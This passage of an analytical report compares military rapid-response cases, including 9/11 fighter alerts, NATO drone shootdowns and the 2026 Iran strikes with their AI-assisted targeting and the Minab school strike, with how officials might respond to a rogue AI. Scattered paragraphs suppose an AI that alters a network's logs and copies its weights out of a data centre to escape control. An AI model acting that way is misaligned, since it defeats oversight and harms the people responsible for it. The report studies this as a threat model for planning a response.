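A government can also avoid the time pressure by arranging for retaliation without its leaders. The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter in the 1980s, largely because it feared that an American strike would kill the leadership and cut its communications. The system was semi-automatic. If certain conditions held, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with political and military leaders, a few officers deep in a bunker could launch special rockets that would transmit firing orders to the ICBMs. Leaders confident in such a system would have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. But the system relied heavily on automation and left launch orders to a few people, which made Blair uneasy, according to the National Security Archive. Perimeter may still have been working in the early 1990s, but its later history is unclear because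 Russia has not released the relevant documents.

US policy rules out handing the decision to use nuclear weapons to AI. In 2024 Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that only humans should make that decision, according to Dumbacher, who worked on the details of the commitment while in government. The commitment she describes would not prevent either country from automating other military decisions, such as when to attack a computer network.

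It also leaves open where the human's information comes from. Dumbacher thinks the main danger of AI here is that wrong information will reach the people in command, and lists early warning and the merging of intelligence data among the places where AI is most likely to enter the system. This can also happen without AI. Humans made every decision during the 1980 alarms, but they sent bomber crews to their aircraft because a 46-cent chip had failed.

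### Which conditions would hold for an AI incident

Nuclear missiles have no obvious use against a rogue AI, apart from a high-altitude explosion meant to damage electronics. The preparation behind them is more relevant, and parts of it would be fairly easy to copy. Officials could decide in advance which connections to cut, whom to call at each company and who may order what, much as in the crisis handbook that Chambers and colleagues proposed. Crews and engineers could rehearse the plan, though their superiors might not attend, as has happened with nuclear exercises.

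A single decision-maker would be harder to arrange for a data centre. The president alone can order a nuclear strike, but a data centre usually belongs to a company and may be in another country, so its owner or a foreign government could have a say. Approval might still be quick if everyone had agreed beforehand.

The comparison is worst for detection. A satellite detects a missile launch in a minute, while the Medicare breach may have gone unnoticed for weeks. Independent confirmation would also be a problem, because an AI that controls a network may be able to alter every log on it, whereas it is hard to fool an infrared satellite and a radar at the same time. Investigators would want evidence from outside the network, such as a building's electricity use, but that would show only that the computers were busy.

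In many cases, the military would also lack known targets. Planners can study a fixed missile silo for decades, but a model's weights can move to another building in minutes. The military also wouldn't know the deadline for responding. Warning crews can calculate when a missile will land, but the time needed to copy a model depends on the network link, and outside observers might not know when the copying began.

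The most useful precedent may be the order to start the bombers' engines. A duty officer could give it in under two minutes, without waiting for certainty or for the president, because it was easy to reverse. Disconnecting a data centre from the internet is similarly easy to reverse. It would annoy customers and might cost a lot of money, but the operator could reconnect it if the alarm proved false. The operator could therefore let an engineer on shift do it on fairly weak evidence while others investigate. The engineer would also need to avoid doing it too often. After the third false warning in two weeks, Brown told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead people to ignore a real one.

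## Fighters on alert: 11 September 2001 and air policing today

Quick reaction alert means keeping armed fighters ready to take off within minutes to intercept an unidentified aircraft. The United States had fighters on such alert on 11 September 2001, when al-Qaeda hijackers seized four airliners and flew three of them into buildings. The fighters intercepted none of the four. In Europe, NATO's alert jets now take off in under 15 minutes, and in 2026 they have shot down several drones over the Baltic states.

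### American Airlines Flight 11

The 9/11 Commission's *Improvising a Homeland Defense* (Staff Statement 17) reconstructs the morning minute by minute. Flight 11 left Boston for Los Angeles at about 8:00 with 92 people on board. The pilots last answered air traffic control at 8:13, when they acknowledged an instruction to turn right. Sixteen seconds later the controller told them to climb, and nobody replied.

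At 8:21 the hijackers switched off the transponder, the device that transmits an aircraft's identity and altitude. The controller told his supervisor that something was seriously wrong, but neither suspected a hijacking, and they followed the procedure for a plane with a broken radio. Shortly before 8:25, a hijacker's voice came over the controllers' frequency. The controller could not make out the first message. The second, a few seconds later, ordered everyone not to move, and he then knew the plane had been hijacked.

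Staff at the Boston control centre reached the Northeast Air Defense Sector, part of NORAD, at 8:37:52. The sector had only four alert fighters, two at Otis on Cape Cod and two at Langley in Virginia. *The First 109 Minutes*, an Air Force history (Jones, 2011), records that the Otis pilots received the order to go to battle stations at 8:41:32. The order to take off followed at 8:46. Flight 11 hit the North Tower of the World Trade Center at 8:46:40, and the Otis fighters were in the air at 8:53.

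| Stage | Start and end | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the hijacking | 8:13 to 8:25 | 12 minutes |
| Reaching the military | 8:25 to 8:38 | 13 minutes |
| Ordering the fighters to take off | 8:38 to 8:46 | 8 minutes |
| Getting into the air | 8:46 to 8:53 | 7 minutes |

Of these 40 minutes, 25 had passed before anyone in the military knew about the hijacking. (Jones puts the crash 15 seconds earlier and the take-off a minute earlier, which changes little.)

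Officers could not have saved the North Tower by acting faster. Otis is 153 miles from New York, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sept. 11, Minute by Minute* (2004) reports that the same fighters later flew to Manhattan at 575 miles per hour. At that speed, 153 miles takes 16 minutes. With seven more minutes for take-off, the pilots would have needed their order by about 8:24, just before the controller realized he was dealing with a hijacking. At twice the speed, they would have needed it by 8:32, six minutes before the military heard about the hijacking.

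The eight minutes spent on the order might have mattered more for the second plane. If the sector had launched the fighters as soon as the phone rang, they could have reached Manhattan at about 9:01 at the earliest, two minutes before United Airlines Flight 175 hit the South Tower. But the military learned about Flight 175 only as it crashed, and the pilots had no permission to shoot at an airliner.

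### The approval route and how officers bypassed it

The official procedure for getting military help was long. A controller would tell a supervisor, and managers would pass the news up to the Washington headquarters of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control. There a "hijack coordinator" would ask the Pentagon's command centre for an escort aircraft, and the command centre would seek approval from the defense secretary's office. If approved, the order would go through NORAD's headquarters in Colorado and a regional headquarters in Florida to the sector, which would launch the fighters. They would then follow five miles behind the airliner and report anything unusual, but there was no plan for them to stop it.

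This procedure rested on three assumptions, according to the Commission's staff, and all three were wrong that morning. It assumed that the hijacked aircraft would be easy to identify and would not try to disappear, that there would be time to go through both chains of command, and that the hijackers would want to land and negotiate, not use the aircraft as a missile.

People at both ends of the route bypassed it. The Boston managers reported upwards, and word reached FAA headquarters at 8:32, but at 8:34 they also began trying to contact the military themselves. One place they tried, a base in Atlantic City, no longer kept fighters on alert. At the sector, Colonel Robert Marr phoned Major General Larry Arnold, who commanded air defence for the continental United States, asking for authority to launch. Arnold told him to "go ahead and scramble the airplanes, and we'd get permission later".

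The fourth hijacking suggests how long the official route might have taken. At about 9:36, the Cleveland control centre asked whether anyone had requested fighters for United Airlines Flight 93, and offered to ring a nearby base itself. The FAA's national command centre replied that people higher up had to make that decision. Thirteen minutes later it raised the matter with headquarters, where an official answered that "everybody just left the room". Two senior officials were discussing it at 9:53. The plane crashed at 10:03, 27 minutes after Cleveland's question, and headquarters never asked for military help.

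Arnold took little risk by acting first, because he could have recalled the fighters at any time. The controllers' shortcut was probably more valuable, because it connected the people who had the information with the officers who had the aircraft. In an AI incident, a company's engineers might well see the trouble before any official does. They would need to know whom to call, or their warning might go unread, as OpenAI's did after the Medicare breach.

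### Fighters without a target

When the order came to launch the Otis fighters, an officer at the sector complained, "I don't know where I'm scrambling these guys to." Flight 11 was sending no transponder signal, so the staff had to search their screens for a radar echo, which shows that something is there but not what it is or how high it is flying. They were still looking when they heard that a plane had hit the tower. The fighters flew to military airspace off Long Island, waited there, and began patrolling over Manhattan at 9:25, 72 minutes after Flight 11's last reply.

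American Airlines Flight 77 was even harder to find. FAA radar tracked it the whole time, but for eight minutes after the hijackers turned off its transponder, the software did not display the echo to the controllers responsible. By the time it reappeared, some of them thought the plane had crashed and the others were looking west, along its planned route. The plane flew east towards Washington unnoticed for 36 minutes. Controllers near Washington spotted an unknown aircraft at 9:32, and their colleagues asked the pilot of an unarmed military cargo plane to identify it. The pilot recognized a Boeing 757, tried to follow it and saw that it had crashed into the Pentagon.

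At 9:21 the FAA wrongly told the sector that Flight 11, which had already crashed, was still flying and heading for Washington. The Langley fighters took off at 9:30 to intercept it. Their order gave neither the target's location nor its distance, so the pilots followed a standard departure plan that took them out over the ocean. They were about 150 miles away when Flight 77 hit the Pentagon. The only suspect airliner the sector tracked throughout was Delta 1989, which had not been hijacked.

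The country also had only 14 fighters on alert, at seven bases, compared with about 1,200 interceptors in 1960, when Soviet bombers were the main worry. Many other fighters were at bases around the country, but ground crews would have had to arm them and commanders would have had to find pilots. More alert fighters near New York and Washington would have cut the flying time but would not have helped anyone find Flight 77.

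### The shootdown order

Vice President Dick Cheney was in a shelter at the White House when he gave the order to shoot down hijacked airliners. He said he had called President George W. Bush soon after arriving there at about 9:58, and that Bush had agreed pilots could fire if a plane refused to turn away. Bush also remembered such a conversation. The Commission's staff found no written record of this call, though the records are incomplete.

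Between 10:10 and 10:15, a military aide told Cheney that a hijacked aircraft was 80 miles away and asked for permission to engage it. Cheney agreed immediately, and agreed again a few minutes later when the aide put the distance at 60 miles. Joshua Bolten, a White House official at the table, then suggested checking with the president, who confirmed the order in a two-minute call at 10:18. The aircraft, Flight 93, had already crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03 after its passengers fought the hijackers, but the Secret Service was watching a display of its projected path and did not know.

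An officer at the White House relayed the order to the Pentagon between 10:14 and 10:19. The sector's staff first saw it at 10:31, in a chat message that Arnold had told his own staff to send. Cheney had decided in seconds, but his decision took between 16 and 21 minutes to reach the sector, and it never reached the pilots. Marr did not pass it on because he did not know what it would entail, and two of his officers held it back because they were unsure how the pilots should carry it out. The pilots circling Washington had orders only to identify aircraft by type and tail number. An order to launch nuclear missiles avoids these problems because the Pentagon sends it straight to crews who have rehearsed it.

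The defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, would normally have passed on an order like this, but he had gone to help the rescuers outside the Pentagon. At 10:39 Cheney told him, wrongly on both counts, that the pilots had their instructions and had apparently already shot down a couple of aircraft.

Other fighters did have permission to shoot. The Secret Service had asked the Air National Guard at Andrews, a base near Washington, for help without going through the military chain of command. The unit's commander, General David Wherley, told the pilots who took off from 10:42 onwards that they were "weapons free", which meant the lead pilot could decide whether to fire. They were protecting Washington at the same time as another group of American pilots who had no order to engage. Bush and Cheney did not know about the Andrews fighters.

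If Flight 93 had not crashed, it would probably have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23. NORAD officials said they would have shot it down. The Commission's staff doubted this, with good reason. The sector first heard about the hijacking at 10:07 and about the shootdown order at 10:31, at least eight minutes after the plane would probably have arrived. The Langley pilots did not know that the threat came from airliners, and their leader thought of Russian cruise missiles on seeing the Pentagon burning.

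A faster order would also have carried risks. At about 10:30, people in the shelter received a report of another hijacked plane five to ten miles away, and Cheney again gave permission to shoot it down. It turned out to be a medical helicopter.

### Quick reaction alert today

According to NATO, its alert pilots get into the air less than 15 minutes after the alarm sounds. The Otis pilots would have met that standard in 2001, as they took off seven minutes after they were ordered to. NATO says staff at three operations centres, in Spain, Germany and Norway, monitor up to 30,000 aircraft movements a day and choose which base should launch. The centres' areas overlap so one can take over from another.

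Fighter crews on alert today get plenty of practice. In 2020 NATO flew about 400 intercept missions, almost 90% of them to meet Russian military aircraft, and kept around 60 jets on alert. In 2025 it launched fighters against potential threats more than 500 times, or about ten times a week, as West reported in the UK Defence Journal. The two totals may not be strictly comparable. By contrast, at the time of the 2001 attacks, the FAA and the US military had not worked together on a hijacking since 1993.

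The numbers seem to have risen sharply since then, although the evidence here covers only one month. Launches to intercept Russian aircraft along NATO's eastern edge were up by more than 250% in July 2026 compared with July 2025, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *NATO fighter scrambles to intercept Russian aircraft jump 250% in July* (2026). NATO commanders said that Russian aircraft had repeatedly approached without flight plans and with their transponders off. In most such encounters, the fighters identify and escort the aircraft, and nobody has to decide whether to shoot.

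Drones have made that decision more common. In September 2025, Dutch F-35s under NATO command shot down several during an incursion, according to Joint Base San Antonio. NATO responded with Eastern Sentry, an operation that sent extra fighters and air defences to the region. At a summit in Ankara in July 2026, NATO members agreed to turn Baltic air policing into an air defence mission. The change took effect in August, according to Daily Baltic's *NATO shifted Baltic air policing to air defence mission in August* (2026). Air policing relied mainly on fighters intercepting other aircraft. The new mission also uses land- and sea-based missiles and special defences against drones, and commanders can move all of these where needed.

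### Who may order a shootdown

The New Voice of Ukraine's *NATO authorizes Baltic fighter jets to shoot down drones and aerial threats* reports that Lithuania's president, Gitanas Nausėda, described air policing as a peacetime mission in which fighters respond to incidents by escorting the aircraft involved. He said pilots could now destroy drones and other threatening objects. But NATO jets had shot down drones over Estonia in May and Latvia in June, before the summit, so the power to fire was not entirely new, and the change was probably more about who had to approve firing first.

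Under the old arrangements, who decided how to respond to an intruder depended on the case. Admiral Giuseppe Cavo Dragone, who chairs NATO's military committee, told reporters that the decision might rest with the pilot or go up to the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, the American general in charge of NATO's operations, according to Defense One (2025). One consideration was whether the intruder was known to be armed. Each government also set its own rules for how and where commanders could use its weapons. Some allies complained that this patchwork of rules slowed the response to drones, according to European Pravda's *ЗМІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Politico.

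The supreme commander, General Alexus Grynkewich, now holds the authority to engage and delegates it through the operations centre in Germany to the pilot, according to Großwald's *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission*. Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said that there were no longer any restrictions preventing the pilot "from pressing the button". That may be a little too strong, because NATO has publicly described Grynkewich as responsible for the whole mission but has not specified who may order a pilot to fire. The proposal that diplomats described to Politico before the summit was largely about letting him move equipment and set readiness levels without formal approval. Governments may well have kept some of their own rules.

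A country can also authorize its own pilots in advance. On 17 September 2026, a fast object flew towards Poland from Ukraine, and Poland's operational commander gave F-16 pilots permission to shoot it down if it crossed the border. It came down four kilometres short, according to Großwald's *Poland's Operational Commander Issues a Pre-Authorised Shoot-Down Order for a Jet Drone* (2026). Had it crossed, the pilots would not have had to wait for authorization before responding.

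The order was usable partly because its condition was simple. Radar operators can see whether something has crossed a border. Cheney's order, by contrast, as it reached the sector, applied to aircraft "of interest" that did not respond, and the officers had to work out what that meant. If a government wanted to authorize engineers to disconnect a data centre, a condition such as "if there is a serious loss of control" would probably cause the same hesitation. A limit on the amount of data leaving the building would be easier to apply, though it would miss an AI that stayed below the limit.

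### Launching, finding and firing

To stop an aircraft, a pilot must be in the air, know where the target is and have permission to shoot. On 11 September no pilot had all three:

| Aircraft | In the air | Target found | Allowed to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters from Otis | From 8:53 | No | No |
| Cargo plane near Washington | Already flying | Yes, Flight 77 | No, and unarmed |
| Fighters from Langley | From 9:30 | No, sent after a plane that had crashed | No |
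| Fighters from Andrews | From 10:42 | No, all four planes had crashed | Yes |

Italian pilots identified an object over Lithuania as a drone and shot it down at about 12:20 am on 15 September 2026, about 20 minutes after the military detected it, according to Daily Baltic's *Lithuanian military withholds conclusions after drone shot down* (2026). The response may have taken somewhat longer, because the head of the country's crisis centre said the drone had been in Lithuania for about half an hour, according to Daily Baltic's *NATO fighters destroy drone over Kaišiadorys district* (2026). It fell in a remote rural area.

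This decision was much easier than the one in 2001 because the drone carried no one, while Flight 11 had 92 people on board. NATO pilots had also shot down other drones in the preceding months, and their commanders had just received wider powers to do so. The case is therefore weak evidence of how quickly anyone would approve firing on an airliner.

The Italian jet also shot down the drone without anyone having to settle whose it was. Sytas and Laizans (2026) reported in *Italian NATO jet downs drone in Lithuania* that Italy's defence minister said it "most probably" came from Russia, while his Lithuanian counterpart wanted experts to examine the debris first. The drones that NATO had shot down over Estonia and Latvia were Ukrainian and had strayed off course.

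Finding a computer that a rogue AI is running on would be harder than finding a drone. The nearest equivalent to radar might be the traffic records of an outside network provider, which would show where data was going but not necessarily what it contained.

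## A prepared air campaign: the US strikes on Iran in February 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States began an air campaign that hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. The first strikes came less than ten hours after President Donald Trump's final order, but staff had spent years building the target lists and a month moving forces into place. The strikes that morning also hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A US military database still listed the school as a naval facility.

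### Years, a month, and nine and a half hours

The American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, ran alongside an Israeli one. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, explained at a briefing on 2 March how it had begun. Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026), a transcript of the briefing, contains enough detail to separate three clocks:

| Clock | Length | What happened |
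|---|---|---|
| Planning | Months, in some cases years | Staff developed and refined plans against this particular set of targets |
| Moving forces | About 30 days | Ships, aircraft, troops, fuel and munitions moved to the region |
| Final order to first strikes | 9 hours 37 minutes | Crews loaded the last weapons and moved to their launching points |

Trump gave the order at 15:38 Washington time on 27 February: "Operation Epic Fury is approved. No aborts. Good luck." The first strikes came at 01:15 the next day (09:45 in Tehran). In between, pilots rehearsed their missions once more, air defence crews checked their systems for the expected retaliation, and two aircraft carriers and their escorts sailed towards their launching points. Cyber and space units acted first, disrupting Iran's communications and sensors.

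Moving forces into place took a month, about 75 times as long as the final stage. The US moved thousands of service members, hundreds of fighters and dozens of refuelling tankers. A month may understate the work required, because some units were already on duty. The Vermont Air National Guard's F-35s, for example, had been deployed for an earlier operation and crossed the Atlantic instead of going home.

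Nobody can calculate a full response time for Epic Fury, because the United States chose when to start, so there was no first sign of an attack to count from. The 9 hours 37 minutes covers only the end of the sequence, after detection, attribution and nearly all the target identification. It also isn't a minimum, because American crews may have been ready earlier and waiting. Caine said the timing depended on a "trigger event" carried out by the Israelis. A smaller strike could probably have started sooner.

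The nine and a half hours between the order and the first explosion were still long enough to copy a one-terabyte model out of a building more than 40 times. Each copy would take about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second link.

### Bombers take longer than the order

According to Caine, B-2 bombers flew a 37-hour round trip from the United States to bomb underground sites. Half of that is 18.5 hours, almost twice the time between the order and the first strikes. Winds and refuelling may have made the outbound flight longer or shorter than half the trip, but even a third would be more than 12 hours.

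A B-2 crew due over Iran at 01:15 would therefore have had to take off at about 06:45 the previous morning, almost nine hours before Trump gave the order. A crew that waited for the order would have arrived almost nine hours after the campaign began. Caine listed "bombers from the States" in the opening wave but did not say when the B-2s took off or dropped their bombs, so they could have left before or after the order. "No aborts" would fit an order to aircraft already in flight, though it may just have been Trump's way of speaking.

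Long-range bombers can therefore meet a short deadline only if a commander sends them before anyone has approved the attack. Crews can still turn back, as the fighters launched without permission on 11 September could have, which limits the risk of launching early. But if commanders did this on every suspicion, a B-2 sent out for one would not be available for the next, and its crew would need rest.

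Cruise missiles launched from nearby are much faster. The Tomahawk, which the US Navy fires from ships and submarines, flies at about 880 kilometres an hour. The missile times below assume a direct route, although planners often send missiles the long way round to avoid air defences:

| Journey | Time |
|---|---|
| Tomahawk, 500 km | 34 minutes |
| Tomahawk, 1,000 km | 1 hour 8 minutes |
| Tomahawk, 1,600 km | 1 hour 49 minutes |
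| B-2, United States to Iran | About 18.5 hours |
| Ship at 20 knots, 8,000 km | 9 days |

The last row matters as much as the first three. A destroyer already in range could hit a data centre with a missile within an hour or two of an order, provided that someone had prepared the missile's route and aiming point. If the nearest destroyer had to cross an ocean first, the same strike would take more than a week. The carrier Gerald R. Ford had to cross the Atlantic before it could take part in Epic Fury, and the 30 days include that crossing.

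### How a building becomes a target

Most of the years of planning go into keeping records of potential enemy locations. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, has a database of thousands of these locations, each with a reference number. According to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, each location also has an agency responsible for updating its entry. For Iran, this is usually either the DIA or the intelligence staff of Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East.

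An entry in the database becomes a target only after staff nominate it for attack, legal advisers review it, and a commander approves it. The legal review must establish that the place is a military objective and that the expected harm to civilians is not out of proportion to the military gain. The commander who approves it is usually a three-star general or admiral, or someone higher if the target is sensitive. Planners then choose an aiming point and assign the target to a unit in a daily schedule of flights. US air planners typically start on each day's schedule about three days ahead.

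In another check, called target vetting, analysts recheck the intelligence behind a target. This check is optional, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes Los Angeles Times reporting. A former senior intelligence official told the newspaper it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign.

All this is slow, but nearly all of it can happen before a war. More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours is about one every 86 seconds, which is too little time to review a building for the first time. The pace later dropped. The U.S. Department of Defense's *OPERATION EPIC FURY FACT SHEET* (2026) counts more than 11,000 targets in the 29 days to 28 March, or roughly 360 a day after the first day. Crews may have slowed down for other reasons, such as having fewer targets left or wanting to save munitions,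 but the drop is what one would expect of a force that starts with a full target list and then has to keep refilling it.

Staff could prepare aiming points for a data centre years ahead in the same way, but approval might be harder to arrange in advance. A lawyer reviewing an Iranian missile site knows its purpose. A commercial data centre, however, may serve hospitals and banks, and would become a military objective, if at all, only once a rogue AI was running there.

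### Twelve minutes in Baghdad

With a time-sensitive target, staff cannot do this work in advance, so they spend the available minutes on whatever checks they think matter most.

On 7 April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US intelligence officers came to believe that Saddam Hussein was meeting others at a building in Baghdad's Mansour district. A B-1 bomber carrying satellite-guided bombs was already in the air over Iraq. About 12 minutes after its crew received the coordinates, four 2,000-pound bombs hit the site. Reportedly, about 45 minutes passed between the tip and the explosion.

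The crew could respond that fast because their bomber was already in the air, in effect an alert force waiting for a target. Flying from the United States would have taken many hours. The officers on the ground had also made it easy to approve an attack on Iraq's leaders, who were a known priority. About 33 of the 45 minutes were spent turning a report into coordinates and an order.

The bombs landed where the crew aimed them, but Saddam survived, and American soldiers captured him eight months later. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group that investigated the war's air strikes, estimated that this one killed 18 civilians. It found that US forces had relied heavily on intercepted satellite phone calls to locate Iraqi leaders, and that the phones gave a position only to within 100 metres. A circle of that radius covers about three hectares, which can contain dozens of homes in a crowded district.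 None of the war's 50 acknowledged air strikes on Iraqi leaders killed its intended target.

The bomb was far more accurate than the information about its target, so its accuracy did not help. The same could easily happen in a strike on computers. Engineers might trace a rogue AI's traffic to a network address in minutes, and an aircraft might be overhead with a bomb that lands within a few metres of its aim point, but the address might belong to a relay that only passes the traffic on.

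More time would have allowed the officers to seek a second source before the strike in Mansour, but they might still have reached the same wrong conclusion and killed the 18 people there. They had reason to think that Saddam would leave, and each minute spent checking a target like that raises the chance of bombing an empty building. People planning a strike in advance do not have to choose between checking the target and missing it, which makes the mistake at Minab harder to excuse.

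### What Maven sped up

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage with computer vision. The Maven Smart System that US forces used in Iran does much more. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the software, made by Palantir, combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield, and suggests which unit is best placed to hit a target and with which munitions.

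Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that commanders used to consult eight or nine systems for this. Now an officer can identify a target, choose a way to attack it and pass on the order from the same screen. In late 2024 engineers added Anthropic's Claude, so that users could ask for lists of targets of a certain kind, such as radar stations, in order of importance. After a strike, the system can go through the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. (The government has since barred Anthropic from military work because the company refused to let its models run autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Other companies, including OpenAI, have taken its place.)

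Estimates of the time saved vary by source. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI tools can turn work that took hours or even days "into seconds". Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gives minutes rather than seconds. Stanley spoke at a Palantir conference, where speakers would be expected to emphasize speed. None of these figures comes from a published test, but it's plausible that the software greatly shortened the work of sorting targets and matching them to weapons.

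*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites reports of about 5,000 targets in the first 96 hours, including 2,000 generated by another model, xAI's Grok. The 96-hour figure is hard to reconcile with Central Command's count of 5,500 after 12 days, unless it includes Israeli strikes. The paper also reports that the Pentagon hopes eventually to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour.

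Maven did not speed up the slowest parts of the sequence, such as an 18-hour B-2 flight or a destroyer's voyage, and it did not update the underlying records. If a step that took a day now takes a minute but someone still needs half an hour to check each building, a list of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours to check. Twenty-five analysts could do that in two ten-hour days, and Central Command had a month. But someone has to decide to do the checks, and seeing a finished list on a screen makes it easy to assume the work is done.

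A rogue AI would pose an additional problem, because officers would be using another AI to help find it, on computers that the rogue AI might be able to access.

### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school had once been inside the compound of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite images show walls between the school and the base from 2015, separate entrances to the school by early 2016, and an outdoor play area by 2017. The Washington Post identified these changes using images that anyone can buy or, for the play area, view on Google Earth.

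In 2019 an analyst also noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, so commanders never received the note, according to The Decoder. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends on people typing in updates, and its automated replacement is years late. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody changed the entry, and the images used for the strike were reportedly seven years old.

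A former DIA analyst, whose account Woodcock and Dorsey describe, said internal rules required staff to recheck developed targets every three to five years. Under that rule, someone should have caught the school at least once and probably twice. He also said Iran had hundreds of thousands of potential targets, and that staff had fully developed only a small fraction of them. Rechecking 200,000 places every five years would mean about 110 a day for Iran alone. He said analysts routinely warned their superiors that records had gone years without review, and that the leadership considered the upkeep acceptable.

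There were also warnings closer to the strike. Three people told CNN that officials had ignored repeated alerts to verify old intelligence again, for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The alerts came from the Pentagon's own target-development software. If this is right, the software identified stale information, and people under pressure to finish ignored the alerts.

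The governor of Hormozgan province said on 28 February that the school was attacked at about 10:45, an hour after the campaign began. A father who lost two sons told the Post that he reached the school at about 11:20 to collect them, and that the first missile hit while he was waiting at the door. The school had been phoning parents to ask them to collect their children because of the war. Video appears to show a Tomahawk missile hitting a nearby building. Iran has no Tomahawks, although Trump at first suggested that it might have fired one.

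Accounts differ on what the Americans thought they were hitting. One person told the Post that the target list identified the building as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that, according to a UN fact-finding mission, the United States had intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and did not sufficiently verify it. That would make the strike a little more like the one in Mansour. The explanations are compatible, since the Americans might have expected a commander at what the database called a base, but only the unpublished investigation could settle the question.

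The death toll is also uncertain. The UN mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In March, Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165. A letter to the defence secretary from the Office of Rep. Jason Crow (2026) cites a reported 175, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, a total of 182. Some sources give 168 as the total and others as the number of children, which may explain part of the disagreement. Even by the lowest count, the attack was one of the deadliest US strikes on civilians in decades.

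Changes at a data centre would be harder to see from above than a wall or a playground. The roof looks the same after a company moves a model to another building or rents the same machines to a new customer. Someone would have to confirm the building's use shortly before the strike, probably with evidence from inside it.

### The argument over AI's part

Klare notes that officials told the New York Times in March that the mistake was probably "human error in wartime" rather than the result of new technology. Semafor's sources also blamed people. A former senior defence official told the Post that the United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades, and that he would be surprised if the site had not been on a list already. Earlier history supports these accounts. In May 1999, with no AI involved, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because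 planners had put a Yugoslav arms agency at the wrong address and their databases still had the embassy at its previous one.

Bloomberg's sources inside the military review described a larger role for Maven. According to EconoTimes, the records listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, Maven included it in the sites it recommended for the first day, and some Central Command staff trusted the recommendations too much. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. This is consistent with Bloomberg's account, since Bloomberg never reported that the software had ordered the attack.

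Woodcock and Dorsey think that whether the AI misidentified the school is too narrow a question. In their view, AI carried an existing bad record into an attack faster and left people less time to doubt it. They value the slow, annoying parts of the process because that is when people check things. This seems right, but it doesn't show that the school would have survived without Maven. The attack came at the start of a war whose date the United States chose, and staff could have rechecked the first day's list during the month before, so the shortage of time was at least partly a decision.

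Staffing was also a decision. Crow's letter says that Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had reportedly shrunk from more than ten people to one full-time employee, and a Pentagon centre supporting such teams from over 30 to seven. Bloomberg reported that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site before the strike. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early days, told the Los Angeles Times there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He said he could barely find people to do targeting work as early as 2017.

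Faster software can also help with checking. Some targeting experts want an automatic comparison with public sources such as Google Maps, which might well have flagged the school. Central Command and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), citing Bloomberg. The software can now look for inconsistencies in the intelligence and help analysts judge whether civilians use a building, but it still cannot correct the official database. The old software already produced alerts, so the new ones will help only if officers have time to act on them and the authority to delay a strike.

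### The state of the investigation

US officials knew what had happened much sooner than they were willing to say. An official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been hit (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). One of CNN's sources said officials knew "within days" how the mistake had happened. By 11 March the New York Times had learned of a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible. In *Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch called for the findings to be made public. It argued that a mistake based on old data is not automatically blameless, because the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target.

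KEYT reports that the independent investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. An official attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and needed further examination. *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that Cooper said in May the inquiry was "coming to an end". The same month, he told a House committee that the attack "correlated" with a US strike, the closest the military has come to accepting responsibility. In June, Trump said that "nobody did that on purpose" (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*).

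The UN mission published its own conclusions on 17 September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had attacked the school and that the attack was a war crime, because they had acted recklessly and not just carelessly. It found no evidence that the school was used for military purposes. American officials did not reply to the mission's requests for information and a meeting, so its account of what they knew relies on other sources.

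In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold back the Pentagon's report until after the November midterm elections. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) also described the plan. Crow asked for a release date by 26 October. As of 23 October, almost eight months after the strike, the Pentagon had neither published the findings nor said when it would.

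## Drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026

Iran fired drones and missiles at Gulf states that host American bases in response to the American and Israeli campaign. About 30 hours after the first strikes on Iran, a drone hit an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). AWS rents out computers and storage. By the next morning it had lost a second site in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

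### Two waves

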